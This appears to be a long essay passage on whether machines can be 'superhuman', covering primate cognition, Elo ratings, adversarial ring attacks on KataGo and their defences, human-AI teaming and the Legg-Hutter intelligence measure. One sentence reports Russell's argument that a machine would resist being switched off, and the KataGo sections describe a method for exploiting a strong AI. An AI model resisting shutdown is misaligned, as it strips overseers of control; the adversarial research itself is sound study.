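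Comparative psychologists have had more success with closely related species. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and using a tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, following a gaze and understanding a pointing gesture. Children and chimpanzees both got about two thirds of the physical tasks right, and orangutans did slightly worse. On the social tasks, the children got about three quarters right and both kinds of ape about a third.

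The gap between the species was almost entirely on one type of task, which does not fit the idea that a chimpanzee is a slightly less intelligent human. But the chimpanzees included adults, and the children would have done far better on the physical tasks a few years later. Critics such as the primatologist Christophe Boesch also objected that the apes had to read the signals of a human experimenter, while the children were tested by a member of their own species. How an animal grew up matters too. Tomasello and Call (2011), in *Methodological challenges in the study of primate cognition*, warn that captive populations of the same species are not always comparable, and that nobody can be sure the results hold for wild ones.

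Across a wider range of primates, something like a ranking does appear. Robert Deaner and two colleagues (2006) pooled published experiments on non-human primates and found that some genera did better than others across many kinds of test, with the great apes at the top. They found no strong evidence that any genus was especially good at one kind of test. In a follow-up, Deaner, Isler and colleagues (2007) compared this ranking with measures of the brain. Absolute brain size predicted it best, better than brain size relative to the body. So Kelly's line may roughly exist for non-human primates, but it includes only one of his eight animals, the gorilla.

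A species has a *general factor* if individuals who do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. This is a separate question from how species rank against each other. *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed the evidence on both. The best evidence for a general factor within a nonhuman species came from rodents, since mice that learn one task quickly tend to learn others quickly. The evidence for chimpanzees is mixed. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) tested 99 chimpanzees, found a general factor, and estimated that about half of the variation in it was inherited. But when Herrmann and colleagues (2010) reanalysed the scores of their own chimpanzees and children, they found that no single factor explained the pattern in either group.

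The journal printed the review alongside commentaries, many of them critical. In one, David Shuker and colleagues argued that general intelligence doesn't help us understand how cognition evolved. Animal tests are also more vulnerable than human tests to differences in motivation and temperament. A calm and hungry animal will probably do well on every test that offers food, which produces a general factor without any general intelligence. Even a real factor describes a tendency with exceptions. Great apes could outrank other primates overall while a monkey with a smaller brain still beat them at remembering where it had left its food.

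Kelly is probably right that the eight animals have no complete order, and wrong if he takes this to mean that no two minds can be ranked. Chimpanzees and humans are a good example of a pair that can be. According to the abstract of Matsuzawa's *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), chimpanzees were ahead on briefly shown numerals but less proficient at several other tasks, including imitation and matching across the senses. If short-term memory for numerals is the only ability in which chimpanzees are ahead, humans still meet Bostrom's "virtually all" standard relative to them, but not Good's stricter one.

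### Russell's reply to Kelly

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell first answers Kelly as Felten did, by saying that a machine could exceed us in every relevant dimension. But he doesn't think the argument needs such a strong assumption. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, he writes, and short-term memory is an important dimension of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to chimpanzees and other species that "survive only because we deign to allow it", and to the species we have already wiped out.

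The practice studies weaken his example more than his argument. If trained people could match chimpanzees on every version of the numeral test, he could use Kelly's squirrel and its acorns instead. If humans matched or beat chimpanzees on every measure, "smarter than a chimpanzee" would have a clear meaning.

Russell accepts that we can't rank all humans in strict order of intelligence, and he calls comparing the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine "quite meaningless", so he isn't defending a single scale. Kelly could therefore accept everything Russell says about chimpanzees and still maintain that "smarter" has no overall meaning. But he couldn't treat this as a reason to stop worrying about machines, because the chimpanzees' position would be just as bad if nobody had ever used the word "smarter".

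Russell has in effect shifted from ranking minds to comparing what humans and chimpanzees can bring about. People can decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, and chimpanzees have no comparable power over people. This comparison uses "superhuman" in the sense of outcomes, with humans as the stronger party, and it doesn't require weighing memory against language.

Comparing outcomes avoids having to decide how to weight different abilities, but it still needs a baseline. An adult chimpanzee is stronger than most people and would probably win a fight with an unarmed person. Humans are ahead if we compare the two species, or if the person has a rifle and a radio. Likewise, a machine could be stronger than any individual but weaker than a government, so whether it was "superhuman" would depend on which one we compared it with.

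Big effects don't always come from intelligence. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began filling the atmosphere with oxygen and, without intending to, changed the prospects of almost everything that has lived since. When we judge intelligence by outcomes, we should therefore count only the effects that someone can steer. Human power over chimpanzees passes this test because people could decide to stop endangering them, and chimpanzees can't make them stop. It passes less neatly than Russell's wording suggests, though, because people endanger chimpanzees mainly by clearing forests, hunting and spreading disease, usually without having decided anything about chimpanzees as a species.

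### Where human power comes from

Russell moves from comparing abilities to comparing power without saying which abilities produced the power. Not all of them can have, because if chimpanzees really are better than us at remembering numerals, this has given them no power over us. Matsuzawa has speculated, though, that such a memory helps them keep track of attackers in fights between groups.

Human power over chimpanzees seems to depend on more than individual intelligence. People with brains much like ours lived in Africa for well over 100,000 years, and for most of that time they probably couldn't have wiped out the chimpanzees. Since then our numbers, tools and institutions have changed far more than our brains have. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the explorers Burke and Wills to show how little a clever person can do without inherited knowledge.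 They died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived and knew how to prepare the local plants. John King, the last survivor of their party, lived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Herrmann and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They argue that small children are not much better than apes at dealing with objects but are much better at learning from other people, which later lets them acquire their culture's knowledge. Matsuzawa also gives sharing a central role. He writes that early humans hunted in groups, raised children together, and had to pass knowledge and skills from one generation to the next to survive.

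But culture and cooperation need minds that are capable of them. Chimpanzees also live in groups and have traditions. Those at Bossou in Guinea crack oil-palm nuts with stones, while those at Gombe in Tanzania don't, although they have stones and nuts too. Young chimpanzees at Bossou learn by watching, and take until the age of four or five because the adults tolerate them but don't actively teach. These traditions have not grown into anything like human technology, presumably because of some difference in individual minds. Read and colleagues favour the size of working memory as the explanation, and link it to the complexity of our technical and social worlds. If they are right, our power over chimpanzees rests partly on working memory, the ability in which Russell thinks chimpanzees are ahead of us.

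Individual intelligence may have been necessary for human power but not sufficient, which makes the comparison harder to apply to machines. If learning from others and working together in large numbers mattered most, a machine might gain power over people without outperforming the best of them at any single problem, as long as many copies could share what each had learned. If individual reasoning mattered most, we should look at how well one machine solves problems by itself. Kelly would say that neither is enough, since he argues in The Technium that no amount of thinking will discover how cells age without many experiments, which take time and equipment.

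Chimpanzees also never built us, trained us or had a switch to turn us off. Their situation shows how badly things can go for the weaker side when the difference in power is large, but it isn't evidence that machines will become the stronger side. Russell makes that case separately, arguing that a machine pursuing almost any objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and that a superintelligent one would have thought of a way to do so.

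## Calculators, chess and Go programs: superhuman at a named task

Kelly's calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and we can say so without a theory of intelligence. We only have to name a task, decide how to score it and choose a person to compare the machine with. The fastest people in the world at mental arithmetic need about fifteen seconds to multiply two eight-digit numbers, while a chip needs a tiny fraction of a second and makes no carrying errors.

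Even here, the result depends on the scoring rule. Typing in the numbers takes several seconds, so the machine's lead shrinks if timing starts when the problem appears. The answer also has fifteen or sixteen digits, and a cheap calculator displays only eight. If every digit is required, the mental champion passes and the calculator shows an error. A laptop doing exact arithmetic wins under either rule.

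Arithmetic also covers several tasks. In Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese clerk with an abacus beat an American soldier with an electric calculator in four contests out of five, losing only at multiplication. Because he used an abacus, the clerk is a different baseline from a person calculating in their head. Later machines overtook people, and *Pathways to AGI* points out that they have been superhuman at complex calculation for decades without this leading to claims of AGI.

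### Chess and the Elo scale

A chess game produces a win, a loss or a draw, with no measurement of how well anyone played. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual way of turning such results into a scale. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If A and B have the ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant, often 10 for top players. With K at 10, a favourite with an expected score of 0.76 who draws loses 2.6 points. A player whose rating is too low will keep scoring more than expected, so the rating will rise until expected scores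 match actual results.

The formula can also be used in reverse to show that a player who scores a share p of the points is ahead by 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) applies this to Go. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against one of its predecessors, which is a lead of 70 points. An earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, which is a lead of 240 points, though five games are too few to estimate the lead precisely.

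The formula uses only the differences between ratings. We could add 1,000 to everyone's rating and no prediction would change, so a player at 2,800 isn't twice as good as one at 1,400.

Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human chess player, has had a rating of about 2,840 in recent years. Enthusiasts who run tournaments between chess programs, or *engines*, rate the best one, Stockfish, at about 3,650. Taken at face value, the gap of roughly 800 points means Carlsen would score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

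But Carlsen earned his rating against people, while Stockfish earned its rating against other engines, on fixed hardware and at fixed speeds. People and engines have played hardly any games against each other, so the same rating may not mean the same strength on both scales. An estimate in Go shows how large the error can be. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate a human-scale rating for a version of AlphaZero by linking it to weaker programs that had played people. Linking it through Pachi gave 3,813, just below the world's top player at 3,845. Linking it through GNU Go gave 3,174, which is roughly 300th in the world.

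Even with an error of that size, we can be sure that the best engine is superhuman at chess, though not by how much. If the true gap were only 200 points, Carlsen would still expect just 24 points in a hundred games. Direct matches also support this conclusion. In 2005 the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the world's top ten, 5½–½, and a year later the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. Engines have become far stronger since then.

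Elo's formula also assumes that if A has odds of three to one against B, and B has three to one against C, then A has nine to one against C. No set of ratings can therefore describe three players who beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Strong chess players rarely do this, so one number per player summarizes their results fairly well. In Go, researchers found a circle that includes one of the strongest programs in the world.

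### A Go program that beats professionals and loses to a weak player

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A connected group of stones is captured when enemy stones fill every point next to it. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still describes it as state of the art. It learned mainly by playing against itself. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move.

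Wang and colleagues estimated that, without search, the KataGo network they studied was as good as a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,740 on the scale used for human players. With 512 visits of search per move, its rating rose to about 4,500, some 650 points above the best human's. By Elo's formula, the best human would score about two points in a hundred games against it.

The researchers then trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played about a million games, mostly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It had no access to the internals of KataGo's network, but it could get the network's output for any position. The first attack led KataGo to end the game too early, and it worked only when KataGo did little or no search. A simple rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

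The second attack was harder to stop. The attacker builds a small group, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a clearly superhuman setting. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

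The attacker is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, who in turn beat amateurs. Its results against KataGo would put it more than 600 Elo points ahead of that program, and so above 5,100 on the human scale, but its results against amateurs would put it near the bottom.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

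KataGo is far better than the best human at Go against opponents who play normally. Ratings measure this because they average over the opponents in a pool. But KataGo makes a blunder that beginners can learn to avoid, and an opponent who knows about it can induce it repeatedly. Someone who wants a sparring partner should care about KataGo's average performance, but its worst case matters more when a lot is at stake in one game against an opponent with time to prepare.

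Losing a ring of stones this way is a bad blunder by human standards, however many games it took to find the weakness. The contest was arguably unfair to KataGo, which couldn't learn between games. Nobody has looked for a human champion's weaknesses by playing a million practice games against them under the same restriction. Champions may have such weaknesses too, but a person who lost this way would probably recognize the attack the next time.

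Measuring a Go program against "the worst opponent" also requires a limit on that opponent's computing power. Nobody plays Go perfectly, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could beat any player simply by playing better. Wang and colleagues therefore report that training their attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### What the defences achieved

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of protecting a Go program. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, which was to start a small share of its practice games from positions with the dangerous rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against it. For the third, they built a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer,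 in case the old type was causing the weakness. They then trained a new attacker against each defence.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate, at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used variants of the ring. Humans find the variants similar and about equally easy to handle, but the programs had apparently not learned the general idea. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that exploits the mistake.

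More training and more search made attacks on KataGo harder but not impossible. Extra practice made it immune to the original attacker, and defending against any one known attack took little compute. After the nine rounds, another new attacker won 81 per cent of games against KataGo with 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when KataGo had 4,096. These figures describe networks from 2022 to 2024, and a later network could do better or worse.

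### Which humans?

KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it every day, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness until their program found it. Pelrine won by exploiting a weakness that a computer had discovered, though he played without one. What his victory proves about unaided people depends on whether we count him as a human or as a human with a tool.

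*Pathways to AGI* finds the same ambiguity in companies' definitions of AGI, which compare machines with "humans" without specifying which ones. In chess, the possible baselines are very far apart. A program rated 2,000 would beat nearly everyone, since most people barely know the rules, but would lose to any grandmaster. Home computers were better than the average person at chess in the 1980s, but the usual date for surpassing the best player is 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

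A team is not always a harder baseline than its best member. In 1999 Kasparov won an internet game against "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on each move with advice from several young champions. So a program that beats the best individual at chess may well beat a crowd too. In other work, such as building an airliner, the team is far stronger because no individual could do it alone.

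The right comparison depends on why we are asking. A hospital that wants to replace an average radiologist should compare a program with average radiologists. Anyone who worries about losing control of a machine should compare it with organized groups of people using all their tools, including other machines, because those groups are what could stop it.

### A human and a machine together

The parody's fifth argument compares a human using a machine as a tool with the machine alone, and claims that the two together will always be larger. In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues recommend research on attaching machines to the body and suggest stilts as a promising start.

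The premise is true of size, but it can fail for tasks that need judgement. A human choosing between moves can choose the wrong one.

A human and a machine working together can always do at least as well as the machine alone, because the human can follow the machine every time. But a human who sometimes overrules the machine has to know when to defer to it. In chess, overruling an engine improves the team's play only if the player is right more than half of the times they do it. Suppose a player and an engine disagree in 100 positions, one of them is right in each, and the engine is right in 95. A player who overrules the engine in 20 of these and catches 4 of its 5 errors has shown remarkable judgement. The team still gains only 4 good moves and loses 16.

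Human-machine teams once had an advantage in chess. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and engines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) credited the amateurs' skill at managing the machines and wrote that human-machine teams had dominated even the strongest computers.

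Engines have since become so strong that it's hard to see what a person could add. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, almost all games in recent world championship finals have been draws. If human judgement still added much, players with better judgement should win more often. But good play by both sides may lead to a draw anyway, in which case the results wouldn't show what people still add.

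Outside chess, the best evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, while adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. Combinations also fell short in tasks that involved making a decision, and did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

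In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of the doctors use the language model GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, only slightly more than the 74 per cent scored by those without it, although GPT-4 by itself scored about 90.

These experiments used older AI systems, and most participants had little practice working with one. With training, people might learn when to defer to the machine. Still, the results show that a human with a machine does not always beat the machine alone. They also suggest that the human's contribution tends to shrink, and may become negative, as the machine's advantage over the human grows.

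### Comparing machines with firms

People usually do difficult work in organizations. In an economic model, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, therefore compare AI with firms as well as individuals. Every worker, human or machine, has a profile with a score for each task skill and one for coordination, the ability to work well with others. They then define:

- *Supercompetent* AI scores higher than every human on every task skill.
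- *Superintelligent* AI dominates every average profile that a firm of humans could have, including coordination.
- *Minimal AGI* has a profile that some firm of humans could match on average.

A machine that scores above every individual on every skill also scores above every firm's average, because an average is never higher than the highest score in it. The second definition is therefore less demanding than it first seems, even though a firm can combine the strengths of many people. Superintelligence adds better coordination to supercompetence. Firms matter when we ask how much their workers can produce.

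In the paper's example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. A product needs both skills, so competence is the harmonic mean of the average scores, which punishes a weak spot:

L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 for each skill and has a competence of 5. Suppose a machine scores 4 for both skills. It is more than twice as competent as any of these people alone, but less competent than the firm. Coders are still better at coding, and writers at writing. People who agree on all the scores could still disagree about whether the machine is superhuman, depending on which comparison they use.

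Coordination limits how large a firm can usefully become. In the example, coders and writers with a coordination score of 0.75 do best in firms of six, producing 13.8 units per person. A machine that scored 9.1 on both task skills would be supercompetent. But if its coordination score were only 0.1, it would produce at most about 11.7 units per copy under the paper's formula, however many copies worked together. Imas and colleagues think present AI systems are still fairly poor at coordinating, so this case is plausible.

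They also define *supercooperative* AI, without reference to people. Copies are supercooperative if output per copy keeps growing without limit as more of them work together, which in the example happens when the coordination score exceeds 1. The example requires this for superintelligence, but the general definition does not. The best human coordinator in the example scores 0.97, so a machine that scores 10 on both tasks and 0.98 on coordination would be superintelligent by the general definition but only supercompetent by the example's.

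In the model, adding a human can reduce output. If one of the coders joins 100 copies of a machine that scores 10 on both tasks and 0.96 for coordination, the formula gives a total output about half a per cent lower, because the coder's weaker coordination slows down everyone else. A sensible firm would therefore leave the coder out. The parody's fifth argument fails here for the same reason as in the experiments.

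People could still have work once machines were better at everything. In the example, a copy of the machine costs 1 unit to run, while people will work for as little as a quarter of that. Even after the machines become superintelligent, some coders and writers keep their jobs in a small market because they are cheap for what they produce. Imas and colleagues stress that these are model results, not forecasts, and that they don't consider what happens if such machines keep improving.

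## The Legg–Hutter score: one formula for all intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter proposed a universal metric for intelligence, ten years before Kelly allowed that somebody might discover one. Their formula assigns a single number to any person, animal or machine that can act and receive rewards. They based it on what experts' definitions of intelligence had in common, which they summed up as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

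### How the formula works

An *agent* chooses actions, and an *environment* returns an observation and a reward after each one. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps count may notice that they are biased and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or test can take this form.

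Their score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with one term in the sum for every environment μ in the set E. The symbols mean:

- π (pi) is the agent, described as a rule for choosing the next action after any history.
- μ (mu) is an environment, described as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all *computable* environments, which are those whose probabilities a computer program could work out.
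- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits has about one in a million. The values of V are the agent's profile, with one metric for each environment, and Υ combines them into one index.

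Legg and Hutter restrict total reward so that they don't have to choose a time limit, which could change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, and each environment determines how much early rewards count compared with late ones.

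An infinite number of environments can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58, but an intelligent person bets on the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

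Simplicity is also different from importance. The rules of Go fit into a short program, while a realistic simulation of a kitchen probably needs a much longer one, so the score gives more weight to Go than to cooking.

Legg and Hutter estimate how some agents would compare. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it can only play chess, and chess is one environment among infinitely many. A simple program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it learns a little in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It treats each environment's weight as the probability that it is in that environment, revises the probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

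Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialized for processing information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning programs might do about as well. A program could therefore score higher than people even if people were better at everything they cared about.

### Why nobody can compute the score

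To find the shortest program that produces something, we would have to check that no shorter program produces it. Some shorter programs run forever, and there is no general method for determining which ones will stop.

No program can calculate K for every string of digits. Suppose one could. We could then write another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose K is more than a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can produce, which is a contradiction.

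We can still approximate the score. The length of any program that describes an environment is an upper limit on its K, and finding a shorter program lowers the limit, though we never know when we have reached the true value. For this reason, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the score "only asymptotically computable". They built a prototype test that generates random programs, uses them as environments and averages an agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often, so simpler environments get more weight. But they had to choose a programming language, which affects the result.

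### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the *reference machine*, the idealized computer that runs it. If a machine has a built-in command for playing Go, the description of Go is very short. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one machine, the maze takes 1 bit to describe and the card game takes 2, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. On another machine, the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

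| | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Score with maze 0.5, cards 0.25 | Score with maze 0.25, cards 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.475 |

A leads by 0.6 in the maze and B leads by 0.6 in the card game, so whichever leads in the environment with the shorter description gets the higher score.

A well-known theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change K. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of the interpreter. If a description is millions of bits long, a 100-bit interpreter hardly affects its length. But the score weights each environment by 2 to the power of minus K, so 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰.

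Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They suggest using only simple machines, and expect that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

### How far the choice can move scores

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how bad the problem can get. They use a version of the score in which later rewards count for less, and prove that some choice of machine brings AIXI's score as close to 0 as we like, while other agents score close to 1.

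The proof starts with AIXI's first move, which we can determine in advance because AIXI has not yet learned anything. We then describe an environment that gives no reward ever after this move and full reward forever after any other. We choose a machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.99.

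Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, comes as close as we like to the top score on some machine.

A rigged machine doesn't have to look very strange. In the example, every other environment keeps 1 per cent of its former weight, as if its description were about 7 bits longer. Leike and Hutter consider allowing only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. They object that somebody would then have to choose the standard machine.

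They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by having machines imitate each other at random, with imitation more likely when the interpreter it required was shorter. He wanted to see which machines came up most often in the long run, but their frequencies never settle on stable values.

One reply excludes at least the silliest results. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allow negative rewards and consider machines that give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward becomes an equally large punishment. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so its gains and losses cancel out and it scores zero. An agent that does nothing therefore can't count as highly intelligent on such a machine. But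 the machine could still give more weight to the maze and its mirror image than to the card game and its mirror image, so the dispute between A and B remains.

Another possibility is a standard that doesn't depend on the machine. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, whose average performance over time approaches the best possible in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good test of intelligence. BayesExp has to keep trying actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. An agent could also pass by falling into a trap where rewards are low whatever it does, because it would then be doing as well as any agent could in its position.

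### Why no agent leads everywhere

Leike and Hutter prove that when the list contains all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. An agent that did would have the higher score on every machine. For any two different agents, there is a first situation in which they act differently. Some environment leads both of them to that situation, then gives the full reward to one and nothing to the other. Another environment does the reverse.

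So Kelly's forecast that "no one entity will do all we do better" becomes a theorem if "all we do" includes every computable environment. But the same theorem implies that a person can't do better than a stone in every environment, because at any point where the person would move, some environment rewards only those who stay still. The theorem is therefore no reason to deny that machines can be smarter than people, since the same reasoning would deny that people are smarter than stones.

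The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, seem to support Kelly too. They show that all search methods do equally well on average if we count every possible problem equally. Something similar holds for prediction. Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. Of the eight possible strings, a learner that repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, a learner that predicts the opposite is right for the other four, and any other rule is also right for half of them.

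This average gives almost all its weight to problems with no pattern. Of all strings of 1,000 binary digits, fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten digits. In a world without patterns, a squirrel that looked for acorns where it had buried them would do no better than one that looked anywhere else. In our world, acorns tend to stay where they are, so memory helps. If a learner meets only 000 and 111, repeating the last digit is always right and doing the opposite is always wrong.

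Bruce Edmonds used the theorems to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems don't apply, because the score doesn't weight environments equally. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes more modestly that any ability to learn depends on assumptions about the tasks. This is correct, but some assumptions fit our world better than others, and finding out which ones do takes evidence that the theorems can't provide.

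### Kelly's trade-offs

Kelly's own argument is about design. "You cannot optimize every dimension," he writes in The Technium. "You can only have tradeoffs." The theory of AIXI partly supports him. AIXI is unbeatable on the weighted average across environments, but *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, accepts that it doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment, and that a specialized program may beat it on a particular benchmark.

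But a trade-off only limits what an agent can do with a given amount of resources. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of computing power between two skills, and its score for each skill is the number of units it gets. It can score 10 and 0, or 5 and 5, but never 10 and 10. An agent with 100 units faces the same trade-off, yet it can score 50 and 50 and beat the smaller agent on both skills, however the smaller agent divides its units. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre uses millions of times as much power. A trade-off inside the brain therefore needn't hold back a machine, although the extra power may not improve every ability.

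Kelly's maxim therefore supports a lasting human lead only in abilities where people are already near the limit of what is possible. He asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Nobody knows the limit for an ability like judging whom to trust, so people could already have reached it.

### An election among environments

*Intelligence via Ultrafilters* (Samuel Alexander, 2019) only compares which of two agents is more intelligent, instead of giving each agent a single score. It treats the agents as candidates in an election and the environments as voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it.

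Counting the votes doesn't work, because there are infinitely many voters and each candidate may get infinitely many votes. Alexander instead uses a rule that specifies which groups of environments are large enough to win. The rule has to meet these conditions:

- All the environments together win, and an empty group loses.
- If a group wins, any larger group that contains it also wins.
- If two groups win, the environments that belong to both also win.
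- If we split the environments into two groups, exactly one of them wins.

Mathematicians call such a rule an *ultrafilter*. It prevents circular rankings. Suppose A does at least as well as B throughout one winning group, and B does at least as well as C throughout another. Then A does at least as well as C in every environment in both groups. Those shared environments form a winning group by the third condition, so A ranks at least as high as C overall.

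With finitely many voters, a rule of this kind always lets a single voter decide everything, as in Arrow's theorem. Rules without such a dictator exist when there are infinitely many voters, but nobody can write one down. Mathematicians prove that they exist using an assumption called the axiom of choice, and the proof gives no way to find out who wins a particular election.

There are also infinitely many such rules, and they rank agents differently. If two agents act differently, each does better than the other in infinitely many environments, so some rules favour the first agent and others the second. Alexander proves results that hold for all of these rules and doesn't pick one as correct. Picking one would raise the same problem as picking a reference machine. The size of an agent's lead also doesn't affect the vote, so a lead of 0.001 in one environment counts as much as a lead of 0.9.

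### How the score is used in 2026

*From AGI to ASI* uses the Legg–Hutter score to support its definitions of AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), but says that this use "is not literal". It takes from the score the idea of a continuum, with AGI at the level of a median human, ASI well above that and AIXI at the top. The paper argues that this continuum doesn't need precise thresholds as long as the gap between AGI and ASI is large.

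The paper bases its actual standard on human performance. As a minimum, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Otherwise they could build an ASI to solve the problem, and no machine would ever count as superhuman. The standard doesn't use the formula, and nobody has calculated where the experts would fall on the continuum.

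Comparing a language model with AIXI is also complicated, because AIXI starts with no experience and learns as it goes, while the model has already trained on an enormous amount of text. According to the paper, a fair comparison would either test the model's learning method from the start or give AIXI the same training data. A comparison with people raises the same difficulty, since an adult has had years of schooling.

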